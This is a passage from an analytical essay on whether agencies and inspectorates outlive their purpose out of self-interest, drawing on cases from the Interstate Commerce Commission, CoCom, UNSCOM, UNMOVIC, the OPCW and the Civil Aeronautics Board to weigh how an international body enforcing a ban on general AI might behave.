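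### International organisations

A ban on general AI would probably need an international agency too, and international organisations also close fairly often. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of international organizations*, found that 218 of the 561 created since 1815, or 39 percent, no longer existed. Organisations with large and varied memberships were more likely to survive. She also found that governments often create a new organisation instead of reforming an old one, so when one closes, another may continue its work.

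Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied a sample of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. Of these, 36 had died outright, 16 had been replaced by a successor, 9 had become part of another organisation and 89 were still operating. They tested whether wars between members, economic decline, flexible treaties or staff size affected the risk of outright death. Only staff size had a significant effect. Organisations with more than 50 permanent staff died less often than smaller ones.

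This comes closer than any of the other counts to supporting the claim about self-interest, since a large staff has more jobs to protect and more people to lobby for them. But Debre and Dijkstra leave the cause open. They mention that experienced staff may help governments reach compromises that keep the organisation useful, or that powerful governments may give the most staff to the organisations they most want to keep.

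Their staff data may also exaggerate the effect. They had exact numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers were for organisations that had failed. They coded an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some failed organisations may count as small only because little was written about them.

*The Death of Major International Organizations* (2022), a later study by the same two scholars, identified 21 major organisations that had ceased to exist since 1815. Governments had dissolved major organisations at a considerably lower rate than minor ones.

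An organisation can also exist without achieving much. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 economic organisations and classed about 52 percent as alive, 38 percent as "zombies" and 10 percent as dead. A zombie still held meetings or appeared in the standard yearbook, but its members traded less with each other than their wealth, distance and shared language would predict. Gray argues that organisations stay active when they can attract good staff and let them act independently. By contrast, she writes, the Caribbean organisation CARICOM struggled to recruit senior staff after conditions worsened in Georgetown, where it is based.

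Trade is a rough measure of an organisation's success, because it can be low for reasons outside the organisation's control. It also doesn't reflect success at a new purpose the organisation has taken on. The West African organisation ECOWAS did little for trade but began intervening in civil wars in 1990, and Gray notes that many people consider its peacekeeping arrangements the most effective in Africa.

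An AI inspectorate that became a zombie would pose a different problem from one that fought to keep its ban. It might keep publishing reports and holding annual meetings while member states ignored the rules. Outsiders could then wrongly believe that someone was still controlling the danger.

### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) lasted from 1887 to 1995 and is a standard example of an American agency that outlived its purpose. Congress created it to control the railways after farmers and small merchants complained of secret discounts for large customers and higher charges for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate rates on traffic between states, so only Congress could act.

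The new commission was weak, and some railways found it useful. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became Attorney General, advised a railway president not to try to abolish it. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to become friendlier to the railways as it aged.

Congress gave the commission real power over maximum rates in 1906. By the 1920s, the railways were losing business to trucks, which anyone could buy and drive on public roads. Competition was beginning to restrain rates, as the commission had been created to do. Instead of relaxing the rules on railways, Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act of 1935, which put interstate trucking under the commission as well.

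The commission was partly responsible for this expansion. It had recommended federal regulation of trucks, and one of its members, Joseph Eastman, helped prepare the legislation. But the railways also wanted protection from cheaper competitors, state regulators wanted federal help, and many established trucking companies came to support the law during the Depression, when desperate owner-drivers were cutting prices. Eastman seems to have sincerely believed that unlimited competition was ruining the industry.

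From then on, some companies and workers profited from the commission's rules and wanted to keep them. A new trucking company had to show that the public needed its service, and existing companies could object. A permit might name the goods a company could carry and the roads it could use, so some trucks had to return empty. Because permits were scarce, companies bought and sold them for large sums. In 1948, over President Truman's veto, Congress exempted trucking companies from antitrust law, which let them set rates together. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, bargained for a share of the profits.

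In a 1952 article, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission had come to depend on the railways for political support, and he recommended abolishing it. It lasted another 43 years. The commission was also very slow, taking about ten years to decide whether the Union Pacific could take over the Rock Island, a struggling Midwestern railway. By the time it approved the plan in 1974, the Rock Island was in such poor condition that the Union Pacific had lost interest, and the Rock Island went bankrupt the following year.

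The fight over trucking deregulation in the late 1970s is the best evidence of who was keeping the rules in place. President Carter appointed commissioners who favoured competition, and the Interstate Commerce Commission began approving nearly all applications for new trucking permits before Congress changed the law. Trucking companies and the Teamsters opposed deregulation. In 1982 a jury convicted the union's president, Roy Williams, and several others of conspiring to bribe a senator to obstruct it. Prosecutors did not charge the senator, who had helped pass the deregulation law anyway.

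Two 1980 laws deregulated most railway rates and opened trucking to new companies. The permits lost their value almost immediately, and trucking companies had to write them off. The commission lost most of its work, and its staff fell from about 2,000 in the 1970s to a few hundred by 1995. Carpenter and Lewis mention it and the Civil Aeronautics Board as agencies that budget cuts had arguably made ineffective before they formally ended.

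In its last years the commission sometimes wanted fewer rules than the law required. Trucking companies still had to file their prices with it, but many negotiated lower prices with customers and never filed them. When some of the companies went bankrupt, their trustees sued the customers for the difference. The commission tried to block these claims as unreasonable. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that it could not, because only Congress could change the filing requirement.

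Congress abolished the commission at the end of 1995, during the first year of a new Republican majority, but a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining railway regulation. Linda Morgan, the commission's last head, became the first head of the board. Customers who could ship their coal or grain on only one railway still wanted someone to hear their complaints about rates.

The agency therefore helped extend its own life in the 1930s, but from then until 1980 its clients did more to preserve it. After 1980 it survived mostly because a small remaining group still needed it and Congress had other priorities. A ban on general AI would protect companies selling tool AI from competition, which would give them a reason to defend the ban. That reason would be even stronger if the ban, like the trucking rules, gave them something they could sell, such as a scarce licence for a large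 data centre.

### The tea board and the helium reserve

In 1897 Congress banned imports of poor-quality tea and set up a board of seven tea experts to choose standard samples each year. Government examiners tasted imported tea and compared it with the samples. Later food laws covered contaminated tea along with other foods, so the special system became largely unnecessary. President Nixon tried to abolish the board in 1970, but tea importers defended it because the tests kept bad tea off the market and cost them only a small fee. Congress did not repeal the law until 1996.

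The tasters and importers wanted the system to continue, but both groups were too small to have beaten a determined Congress. The system lasted more because legislators gave it little attention. It cost about $200,000 a year in the early 1990s, less than a tenth of a cent per American, so a legislator who spent a month abolishing it would have saved almost no money and annoyed an industry. An AI ban would be too important for everyone to forget, but a minor part of it could last in the same way. Officials might keep collecting reports about an obsolete type of chip for decades because nobody had removed it from a list.

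The federal helium reserve near Amarillo, Texas, began in 1925 as a supply of gas for airships, which later made it a popular example of government waste. By the 1960s, however, the government was storing helium for rockets and nuclear research. It borrowed from the Treasury to buy the gas, and by the mid-1990s interest had raised the debt to about $1.4 billion. In 1996 Congress ordered a gradual sale of the stockpile to repay the debt.

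The Bureau of Mines, which had run the reserve, was already closing, so the Bureau of Land Management took over. By 2013 the debt was almost paid, and the reserve would soon have lost its authority to sell helium. But it was supplying roughly 40 percent of American demand. Hospitals needed helium to cool their scanners, and chip makers and laboratories also depended on it. So Congress passed a law that year to keep the sales going. The government sold the reserve to a private company in 2024.

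The helium reserve outlived airships because it was still useful, and its customers persuaded Congress to keep it open in 2013. It also outlived the agency in charge of it. A critic who knew only that the government had stored airship gas for 99 years would probably have blamed the agency rather than the customers.

### What a long life proves

An agency's long life is weak evidence that it acted out of self-interest, because useful agencies also last. As an invented example, suppose a useless agency that lobbies hard for itself has a 60 percent chance of lasting 50 years, and a useful one that never lobbies has an 80 percent chance. If an agency is equally likely to be either kind, learning that it lasted 50 years lowers the chance that it was the useless kind from 50 percent to 43 percent.

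The better evidence comes from how people responded to attempts to close the agency or relax its rules. Truckers and their union fought to keep the ICC's permit requirement while the commission was granting permits freely, and hospitals and chip makers asked for the helium sales to continue. Self-interest would be the best explanation only if officials defended a rule that nobody outside the agency wanted, after the reasons for it had gone. None of these three cases fits that description well.

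### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) closed soon after its purpose disappeared. The United States and its allies set it up in Paris in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods, later including advanced computers, from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. It had no treaty and a small staff. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

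CoCom relaxed its rules as the danger faded. In 1990 and 1991 its members sharply shortened the list of restricted industrial goods and loosened the limits on computers, which were based on performance much as an AI ban would be based on a compute threshold. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In November 1993 the members agreed to close the committee, which ended on 31 March 1994.

Several conditions made CoCom easier to close than the ICC. The member governments made all the decisions themselves, so they did not need CoCom's staff to report that the Soviet Union had collapsed. Their companies lost sales because of the restrictions and had no reason to defend them. Most of the people who enforced the controls worked for national customs and trade departments, and they kept their jobs because governments continued to license sensitive exports.

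Some of the restrictions outlasted CoCom. In 1996 its former members joined Russia and others in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agree on common lists and share information, but each decides for itself what to export, and none can veto another's sales. This matches Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that governments often prefer a new organisation to a reformed one. Reforming CoCom would also have been awkward, since Russia would have had to join a body created to work against it.

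The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members and a staff of 13, by Debre and Dijkstra's count, and needs every member's consent to change its control lists. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked many updates, and several other members have introduced matching controls on quantum computers and chip-making equipment outside the arrangement. The rules have become hard to change because one government can refuse, and the staff has had little to do with it.

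An agency enforcing a global ban on general AI would need far more people than CoCom or Wassenaar, because its own inspectors would have to visit data centres and monitor training runs. It would almost certainly have more than 50 staff, and Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations above that size rarely die. If all its members had to agree before relaxing the ban, a single government could keep it in force even if the inspectors wanted it to end.

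## What arms inspectors do when the disarmament is finished

Inspectors cannot prove that a country has no forbidden weapons, because they may have looked in the wrong place. Somebody has to decide when to stop looking, and if inspectors made that decision, they would also decide when their own jobs end. A ban on general AI would raise the same problem, since a copy of a prohibited model is much easier to hide than a missile. Arms inspectors have faced this problem in Iraq, in Syria and under a missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

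### When to stop looking

Suppose a sponsor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country is hiding a weapon, and that a round of inspections would find a hidden weapon half the time. One empty round lowers the chance to 33 percent, two lower it to 20 percent and five to 3 percent. It never reaches zero, and it can level off well above zero if every round has the same blind spot. If there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden weapon would be somewhere the inspectors can never look, no number of empty rounds brings the figure below 9 percent.

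A sensible sponsor stops when another round is no longer worth its cost. If finding the weapon is worth 100 times the cost of a round, the search should continue as long as the next round has at least a 1 percent chance of success, which means six rounds without the blind spot. Inspectors who exaggerated the danger tenfold would get only three more. They would gain much more by exaggerating how easy a weapon is to hide. If they convinced the sponsor that a round would find a hidden weapon only 10 percent of the time, the sponsor would pay for 21 rounds. A sponsor who suspects inspectors of prolonging their work should therefore measure how well they search, for example by hiding dummy objects for them to find.

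The sponsor can also put the burden of proof on the inspected country. In UN News' *Security Council voices full backing for work of UN arms inspectors* (2003), the American ambassador, John Negroponte, says that inspectors in Iraq were not obliged to provide "verifiable evidence of disarmament", because that was Iraq's responsibility. A country that has already destroyed its weapons can no longer hand them over as proof, so it can offer only records and witnesses. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without keeping full records.

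### UNSCOM and the IAEA in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles. It gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. Iraq could not export oil freely until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, so an unanswered question about its weapons could cost the country billions of dollars.

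UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agent and 48 long-range missiles. Its inspectors also learned to distrust Iraqi officials, who denied until the summer of 1995 that Iraq had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, before American and British air strikes. A month later, UNSCOM sent the Security Council a long list of open questions about nerve agent, bacterial growth media and artillery shells. The IAEA, by contrast, had reported by 1998 that few nuclear questions remained and that none of them prevented a move to long-term monitoring.

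Self-interest would predict this difference. UNSCOM had no work outside Iraq, while the IAEA inspected nuclear sites in dozens of countries and would still have work after finishing in Iraq. But a nuclear weapons programme needs large plants and material that inspectors can weigh, whereas a few people in an ordinary laboratory can grow anthrax. The IAEA also had a reason to be overcautious, because it had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991. And governments had lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors, who had jobs to return to.

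The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, concluded that the country had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had probably not rebuilt it. Most of UNSCOM's open questions therefore seem to have come from gaps in the records. The inspectors could not have known this in 1999, and Iraq's earlier lies had made suspicion reasonable.

### What Blix and ElBaradei reported in 2003

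In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The new commission was to employ its own staff, partly because of reports that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA, chaired it. Inspections resumed in November 2002, while the United States was preparing to invade.

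Blix (2003), in *An Update on Inspection*, told the Council on 27 January that Iraq had cooperated fairly well on access but did not appear to have come to "a genuine acceptance" of disarmament. As an example of the accounting problem, he said Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, while an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

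In his *Briefing of the Security Council* (2003) on 14 February, Blix said his inspectors had found no banned weapons, only a few empty chemical munitions. He warned the Council not to assume that the missing items existed. He also questioned a satellite image that US Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented nine days earlier as evidence that Iraq was cleaning up a site before an inspection.

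By 7 March Iraq had begun destroying its Al-Samoud 2 missiles, which exceeded the permitted range. United Nations (2003) records Blix's view, given at a meeting that day, that Iraqi cooperation had accelerated since the end of January and that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said at the same meeting that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

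Blix's request for more time would also have suited an inspectorate that wanted to keep working. Declaring Iraq armed would have strengthened the case for an invasion that was bound to end the inspections, and declaring it disarmed would have left the Council with less need of him. We therefore can't infer his motives from the request alone. But both men also volunteered evidence that made the threat look smaller, despite heavy American pressure to do the opposite. Blix later said he had suspected at the time that Iraq still had banned weapons, but he kept that suspicion out of his findings.

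### UNMOVIC's four years without inspections

UNMOVIC withdrew its inspectors on 18 March 2003, the day before the war began. On 22 April Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, offered to send them back, but the United States preferred its own searchers. UNMOVIC never inspected Iraq again but continued to exist until 29 June 2007.

Its staff spent those years studying satellite images of Iraqi weapons sites and found that many had been stripped or demolished. They traced engines from Iraqi missiles to scrapyards in Jordan and the Netherlands. They also trained inspectors for missions that never took place, and wrote a history of Iraq's weapons programmes that ran to more than a thousand pages. Some of this was valuable, particularly the history, but it did not require a standing inspectorate.

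UNMOVIC could afford to continue because Iraq had paid for it. UNMOVIC received 0.8 percent of the revenue from the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. The programme ended in November 2003, but by then UNMOVIC had saved enough to operate for years. Closing it would have saved the governments on the Security Council nothing, and Iraq, which would have got its money back, had no vote there.

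Arms Control Today reports that the United States and Britain had wanted to end the inspectors' mandate since shortly after the invasion. Other Security Council members objected, particularly Russia, which argued that the inspectors should have a larger role in establishing what had happened to Iraq's weapons. Russia had opposed the war, and a formal UN finding that Iraq had no such weapons would have embarrassed the governments that started it. Russia might also, reasonably, have wanted an independent check on American claims.

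According to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007), the Council closed UNMOVIC immediately and redirected its remaining funds to development. Russia abstained. According to an American diplomatic cable published as Scoop's *Security Council Votes to Terminate Unmovic*, Russia did so because the resolution's sponsors had not given the Council the relevant parts of the Iraq Survey Group's report.

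UNMOVIC's mandate had no expiry date, so only a Council vote could end it, and Russia could veto that vote. This explains the delay even if the inspectors never lobbied. Some of them did think the UN should keep their skills. In 2006 an international commission under Blix recommended that the Security Council set up a small unit able to organise inspections. Blix had retired from UNMOVIC three years earlier and had no job there to protect, so he probably believed in the idea.

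### The OPCW after the last declared stockpile

Inspectors from the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent that eight countries had declared under the treaty. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

The OPCW's budget then rose. The table compares the budgets for 2022 and 2023, from OPCW (2021), with a draft budget for 2025, from OPCW (2024). It leaves out one-off items.

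| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (€ million) | 70.5 | 72.6 | 82.1 |
| All posts | 461 | 464 | 471 |
| Posts in the inspections division | 147 | 147 | 147 |
| Posts on inspection teams | 110 | 110 | 103 |
| Expected payments from states for checks on their own chemical weapons (€ million) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.07 |

The payments in the last row fell by about 96 percent as the old work disappeared, but the inspection teams lost only seven posts. From 2023 to 2025 the budget grew by 13 percent, while consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly 5 percent. The office responsible for confidentiality and security gained eight posts, more than the net increase for the whole organisation. OPCW (2025) cites a break-in by demonstrators at the headquarters in December 2021 as a reason for spending more on physical security. Members approved about €80.7 million for 2026 on the same basis,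 slightly less than the 2025 draft.

Officials had planned for the end of the stockpiles. In the 2022–2023 budget they expected to need fewer inspectors but kept the spare posts, giving some new duties and leaving the others "frozen", without funding, in case a need arose. They did abolish a senior post for overseeing weapons destruction, but reused its position number for a senior chemist in the laboratory.

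Fernando Arias, then the director-general, asked in the same document for an end to the "decade-long hollowing out" of the OPCW's purchasing power. The OPCW estimated that cuts and inflation had reduced its real resources by about 23 percent between 2009 and 2020. The budget also describes one branch's job as promoting, among other things, the OPCW's "continued relevance". The leaders clearly knew that members might question whether the organisation still had a purpose. But most public bodies describe themselves this way, and the OPCW had in fact lost purchasing power. Quinn reports in *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that members adopted the budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions.

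### New tasks and old ones

The OPCW describes its main task since 2023 as preventing chemical weapons from re-emerging. This resembles the goal succession of the American polio charity, but the convention included much of this work from the start. Members must open certain chemical plants to inspectors, who check that nobody is using them to make weapons. Before the pandemic, the OPCW did 241 of these inspections a year. Members approved only 210 for 2026 but 241 for 2027, and India (2025) urged the staff to carry out all 241, which it called a return to the earlier level. India was asking for more inspections even though, as a member, it would have to help pay for them.

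In 2018, over Russia's opposition, members gave the agency a new power to say who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The team that uses this power, which investigated the Douma attack, had eight posts in 2022 and seven in 2025, so it explains almost none of the budget's growth.

The Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which opened near The Hague in 2023, is a larger commitment. It has a laboratory and trains officials and scientists from member states. Voluntary contributions paid for most of the construction, but the OPCW now has to run the building, which gives it a reason unrelated to stockpiles to want a steady budget.

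According to OPCW (2025), inspectorate staff also plan exercises for investigating alleged attacks and for challenge inspections, short-notice visits that one member state can demand at another's site. No state demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. An unused capability can still deter cheating, but outsiders will find it hard to judge how large it should be. Preparing to investigate attacks is easier to defend, because assassins used nerve agents in Malaysia in 2017 and in England in 2018.

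### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW staff doubted for years that Syria had declared everything. In September 2026 Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, accused them of dragging out the matter for more than a decade to find "so-called concealed elements" of the programme, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

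The Syrian government that replaced Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 opened sites to the OPCW, and in May 2026 a team discovered chemical weapons that Assad's officials had never declared. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. In July the OPCW's executive council had approved plans to destroy other material, including ingredients for a nerve agent, and members had restored Syria's voting rights, according to AP. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that on 26 November Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification.

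UNSCOM in Iraq and the OPCW in Syria both refused to close their files because the government's declaration contained discrepancies. Errors in the records explained most of the discrepancies in Iraq, but in Syria at least some of the missing items were real bombs. A sponsor that sees only the refusal cannot tell whether weapons are missing or the records are wrong, so the refusal is poor evidence that inspectors are protecting their jobs.

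Inspectors' behaviour after they gain full access is more informative. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, described "important progress" in Syria that November and said the aim was to make Syria's case a normal one within the organisation. Her staff had just identified more equipment that probably belonged to the weapons programme, which she could have used as a reason to keep treating Syria as a special case. It will take some years to see whether the OPCW closes the case.

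OPCW members designed the funding for Syria with an end in mind. For 2026 they put €438,498 into a special fund that supplements voluntary contributions. The Republic of Korea's *Biennial Program and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) welcomes the fund as a sign of collective commitment. The fund exists until the members close it, but its money will run out unless they vote to add more. UNMOVIC, by contrast, had years of savings and a mandate that continued unless the Security Council acted.

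### A seven-year limit on staff

Staff at the OPCW have less reason than most officials to worry about their agency's distant future. Under a 1999 rule, it is a "non-career organisation" in which most people may serve for only seven years in total (OPCW, 2003).

Suppose that the organisation will close in five years and that its staff are spread evenly over their terms. With a seven-year limit, the closure would cut short the terms of only those in their first two years, about 29 percent of the staff. With 35-year careers, it would affect 86 percent.

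The limit probably weakens the career motive, but Arias still asked for a larger budget under it, even though a director-general can serve only two four-year terms. People who would soon be leaving seem to have wanted the organisation to grow because they valued its work or their own record, and a time limit has little effect on either motive. It may also create a different bias, because staff who must leave will need another job, often with a government, and may hesitate to offend a possible employer.

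The limit also deprives the OPCW of expertise. In OPCW (2023), a decision amending the policy, members acknowledged that the limit might reduce the staff's ability to carry out their mandate. In March 2025 the executive council agreed to allow rehiring in exceptional cases, according to OPCW (2025). Few people know how to inspect nerve-agent munitions safely, so the change is easy to justify. But such exceptions could slowly turn the OPCW from a non-career organisation into one where staff spend their careers.

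An AI inspectorate might suffer less from such a limit, because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly and a regular supply of new engineers would be useful. But many of those leaving would go to AI companies, and could take detailed knowledge of how the inspectors search.

### The On-Site Inspection Agency

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In January 1988 the US Defense Department created the On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) to inspect Soviet sites and escort Soviet inspectors at American ones. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

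The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty's ban had no time limit, but its negotiators set the right to inspect to expire after 13 years, at the end of May 2001. Inspectors could not extend it by citing unanswered questions. The disadvantage appeared later, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Inspections might have missed the new missile even if they had continued, because they covered only sites connected with the old ones.

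OSIA received new work without having to look for it. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush made it responsible for inspections under other arms control agreements, and treaties on conventional forces in Europe and long-range nuclear weapons soon followed. It also supported UNSCOM and helped deliver aid to the former Soviet Union. The government already had trained inspectors and Russian speakers at OSIA, so using them was cheaper than starting again.

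In November 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen announced a reorganisation to reduce the department's overheads. The On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) merged with several other bodies into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency on 1 October 1998. The treaties still required inspections, so the inspectors could expect to keep doing the same work in the new agency. Many were also military personnel on temporary assignments who would have left soon anyway. They therefore had little to gain from resisting the merger.

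### Inspectors, member states or unfinished work

Disagreement between governments, and savings that made UNMOVIC free for them to keep, best explain why it lasted until 2007. OSIA grew because governments signed new treaties. The OPCW still had work to do, as the Syrian bombs proved, and its members had given it a permanent duty to inspect industry. Its leaders did press for more money and tried to keep posts they no longer needed for the old stockpiles. The inspectors' own interests may therefore have affected the OPCW's size, but they do not explain why it still exists.

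These inspectorates had less control over the evidence than an AI agency might have. Iraq, Russia and the United States all had their own information about the disputed weapons and could contradict the inspectors in public.

An AI inspectorate would be unlikely to finish destroying declared stockpiles, because factories would keep making chips for tool AI. Its work would resemble the OPCW's industry inspections, which have no natural end. Arguments about its self-interest would then mostly concern how many inspections it needed each year. A sponsor could check that number if it had measured how often the inspectors found hidden chips.

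## Why the Civil Aeronautics Board argued for its own abolition

In April 1976 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided where American airlines could fly and what they could charge, asked Congress to take most of that power away. Congress did so in 1978 and closed the Board at the end of 1984. None of the arms inspectorates went that far, and an agency that cared only about its own survival would not have either. But the Board had defended its powers until early 1975, and it changed its advice after President Ford, who wanted reform, appointed a new chairman.

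### How the Board kept new airlines out

Airlines asked for regulation in the 1930s, when their industry was growing quickly but losing money. A 1938 law required an airline to have a certificate to carry passengers between states, and the certificate listed the places the airline could serve. Airlines also needed permission to drop a route, change a fare or merge. Bailey's *Air Transportation Deregulation* traces the policy to an assumption that airlines were like railways, where a competitor has to build a second set of tracks. Bailey was an economist who joined the Board in 1977 and helped dismantle its rules, so her account is well informed but not neutral.

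Sixteen airlines that were already flying in 1938 received certificates for the main routes between large cities. The Board admitted no other airline to this group, known as the trunk airlines, in the next 38 years, and it refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service. Applicants faced the same test of public need as new trucking companies. By the 1970s mergers and failures had reduced the sixteen to eleven. The Board did license smaller local airlines, which received subsidies to serve small towns, and it left operators of very small aircraft alone.

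In the early 1970s the Board stopped considering applications for new routes. According to an *Aviation Week* headline from February 1975, cited in the libertarian magazine Reason (1975), the moratorium had ended and the Board denied that it had ever been a policy. Robert Timm, the chairman until 1974, tried to get the airlines a 12 percent return on investment and accepted a golf holiday in Bermuda from them.

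The law did not let the Board control how often an airline flew. Airlines on the same route had to charge the same fare, so they competed by adding flights, and for a decade or more their planes flew only 50 to 55 percent full. The Board's high fares did not make the airlines especially rich because much of the money went to flying empty seats.

### The hearings of 1975

The Board did not control airlines that flew within a single state, so their fares gave an indication of what fares would be without it. In 1965 the law professor Michael Levine found that fares within California were about half those on similar routes between states. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that the Board raised fares by as much as 50 to 100 percent.

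Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Board in early 1975. Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, organised them and compared two routes with similar traffic. Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $18.75 for the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles, or 5.5 cents a mile. Airlines the Board regulated charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington, or 10.4 cents a mile, 88 percent more.

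Part of the difference in fares came from how the airlines used their planes. Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and filled 60 percent of them, so an average flight carried 95 people. American Airlines put 121 seats in the same model and filled 55 percent, or 67 people. If the two flights cost the same to operate, American's cost per passenger would have been about 42 percent higher, which covers roughly half of the gap in fares. The Board's own rules had encouraged airlines to fly half-empty planes. When asked to explain the fare differences, the airlines' trade association could account for only about $6 of the $20 to $30 gap on most routes.

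An article from the Hoover Institution quotes the economist Robert Litan as saying that the only witnesses who favoured the existing system were "the industry and its regulatory agency". The Board's behaviour at this stage therefore fits the claim about institutional self-interest. It had little influence over the result, because Kennedy could compare its fares with California's without its help. Kennedy's subcommittee also asked GAO, Congress's own auditor, to study the question. GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible in the United States* checked and extended an outside economist's estimates of what regulation cost.

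### Dissent among the staff

Some of the Board's employees had already lost faith in its work. Michael Roach, a lawyer who worked there from 1967 to 1974, once had to write the Board's reasons for giving an airline a route. His superiors told him only the airline's name. He invented the reasons, and the Board published them without changing a word. Roach concluded that the Board was simply giving each airline its turn.

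Roy Pulsifer, an assistant director in the office that handled routes, had been persuaded by reading economists. In 1975 the Board asked him to lead a study of its own regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Regulatory reform, report of C.A.B. special staff* (1975), published that July, recommended that Congress end the controls on entry, exit and fares within three to five years. It covered only flights within the United States.

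Career officials gave this advice against the interest of their own agency, but it is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff thought. Pulsifer chose the team: three colleagues and Lucile Keyes, an economist who had criticised the Board's limits on entry since 1949. A group chosen by someone else might have reached a different conclusion. The study does show that the Board's leaders were willing to let known critics examine the agency and to publish what they found.

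### From Robson to Kahn

John Robson became chairman in the spring of 1975 and soon proposed an experiment in which airlines could start and stop service more freely. President Ford was preparing legislation at the same time. The White House's *Airline Regulatory Reform Legislation* (1975), a set of internal memoranda from October, records Ford's decision to send Congress a bill that would remove most route restrictions within five years. In the summary accompanying the bill, the White House (1975) complained that the existing system "protects industry interests instead of the public interest".

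The Board endorsed deregulation the following April, the first American regulatory commission to do so. In June 1976 it asked Congress to remove all economic controls from airlines that carried only freight, going further on cargo than either Ford or Kennedy had. The year before, it had refused to let Federal Express fly five larger aircraft. The company could use only planes that carried up to 7,500 pounds, so it sent several small jets at once on busy routes.

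Cargo deregulation became a trial for the larger reform. The cargo airlines wanted it, and the passenger airlines, which also carried freight, did not oppose it. Congress passed the cargo law in November 1977. Federal Express began buying jets seven times the size of its old ones, and its shipments grew by 38 percent in 1978, compared with 15 percent in 1977. The disruption that opponents had predicted did not occur, which made the passenger bill easier to pass.

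Alfred Kahn, appointed by President Carter, replaced Robson in the summer of 1977. Kahn was a Cornell University economist who had written a standard text on regulation and had chaired New York State's utility regulator. According to the Hoover Institution's article, he decided to deregulate after reading the research and watching the Board at work, contrary to the common belief that he arrived determined to do so. He gave senior posts to Levine, whose California study had started much of the debate, and to another economist, Darius Gaskins. Philip Bakes, from Kennedy's staff, became general counsel, and Roach returned.

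Kahn's team acted without waiting for a new law. It used "show cause" orders, which announced what the Board intended to do and required anyone who objected to explain why it should not. Through these orders, the Board proposed to let airlines sell up to 35 percent of their seats at discount fares and to let any airline fly any route to or from neglected airports such as Newark, Baltimore and Chicago's Midway. This procedure shifted the burden of proof from newcomers, who had previously had to prove that their flights were needed, to existing airlines, which now had to prove that the flights would do harm.

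Bailey says the team chose its early steps so that passengers, cities and airlines would all gain, because visible successes would reassure Congress. The Board let airlines cut fares before it let them raise them. Discounts had already begun under Robson, whose Board approved American Airlines' "Super Saver" fares in early 1977. Reason's *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989* gives Robson, Ford and Ford's transportation secretary, William Coleman, perhaps half the credit that usually goes to Kahn and Kennedy.

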